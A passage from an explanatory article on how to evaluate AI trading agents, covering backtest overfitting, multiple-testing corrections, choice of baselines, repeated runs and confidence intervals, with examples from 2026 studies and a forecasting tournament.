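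Researchers can also estimate the probability of backtest overfitting. They divide the test days into blocks, pick the best version on half of the blocks, and check how it ranks on the other half. They repeat this for every way of splitting the blocks in half and count how often the winner falls below the median on the other half. If that happens about half the time, picking the winner was no better than picking at random. This method needs the daily returns of every version, including abandoned ones, so researchers can't apply it to a paper that publishes only averages.

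Testing many hypotheses on one set of runs raises the same problem. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) studied agents that traded around company earnings announcements. Of its 982 exploratory tests, 151 (15%) gave a result at least two standard errors from zero, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The excess may not reflect skill, because the largest group of these results came from 2020, when buying before every announcement also produced a significant gain. One favourable year can produce dozens of significant results if many tests use data from it.

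The paper mainly compared a multi-step agent with five simpler baselines. None of the differences was statistically significant. The smallest p-value was 0.64 after the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. The agents mostly bought before the announcements. Llama 3.2 3B bought at least 589 times out of 598, so a rule that always buys was a much better baseline for it than holding cash.

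### What the tests could have missed

Wang's results cover six small and mid-size models. Each received the same standard prompt, public prices and published headlines, and made one decision a week about large American companies. Wang notes that an agent with private data or a proven trading signal would be a different system. Agents that trade small companies, or that can do their own research before each trade, might also do better.

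Zhu and colleagues tested larger models but gave them no news. Barton and colleagues included Claude Fable 5 in their replay, but the replay covered only seven days of trading and couldn't distinguish the model's performance from that of two Qwen models.

Most results for the strongest models of late 2026 come from tests other than live or replayed trading. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon on 206 professional tasks. Quantitative trading is one of the benchmark's 11 domains, but a score on separate tasks doesn't show whether a model could earn alpha over months of trading.

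AI bots have improved quickly at live forecasting. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The latest gap (p = 0.935) doesn't show that either team is better, but the result is uncertain enough that either could have a real lead. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, so the near-tie also depends on how the organisers selected the top ten.

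Even a model that clearly beats human forecasters might not have a trading edge, because market prices may already reflect what the best forecasters know. To show an edge, a test would need to report alpha as well as returns and include many more independent bets than most current tests do.

### Baselines, repeats and intervals

A trading report should compare an agent with several baselines on the same days, under the same costs and trading rules.

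| Baseline | What the comparison helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Treasury bills or cash | A gain that came only from interest |
| A market index at the agent's average exposure | A gain from holding stocks while the market rose |
| An equal split among the available assets | An advantage built into the list of assets |
| A simple rule fixed in advance | A result that needs no language model |
| Random choices with the same timing and stake sizes | A gain that came from timing or sizing instead of selection |

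For event contracts, researchers should compare forecasts with the market price, and profits with those of random trades of the same size.

Baselines can also be stronger than a moving average. In KTD-Fin, five of the ten language models beat the Chinese index, but only Qwen3.6-Plus made more than a LightGBM model that Zhu and colleagues trained on earlier price data.

A report should also cover several complete runs of each agent, including failed runs, and every version the team tried. Researchers should choose the main measure before the final test and report an interval for it. *Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) lists reporting estimates without their statistical significance as the first of five common mistakes.

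To interpret an interval, readers need to know which kind of uncertainty it covers. *LiveOption* (2026), a test of agents that trade options, gives a 95% interval for every average, compares models on the same market episodes, and corrects for the number of comparisons. It runs each setup once and calculates the intervals by resampling the episodes. The intervals therefore show how much the results depend on the choice of episodes, but not how much the results would change if the same model traded those episodes again, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

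Publishing every run's orders and daily account values would let other researchers check these calculations, add baselines and repeat the factor regression without paying to run the models again.
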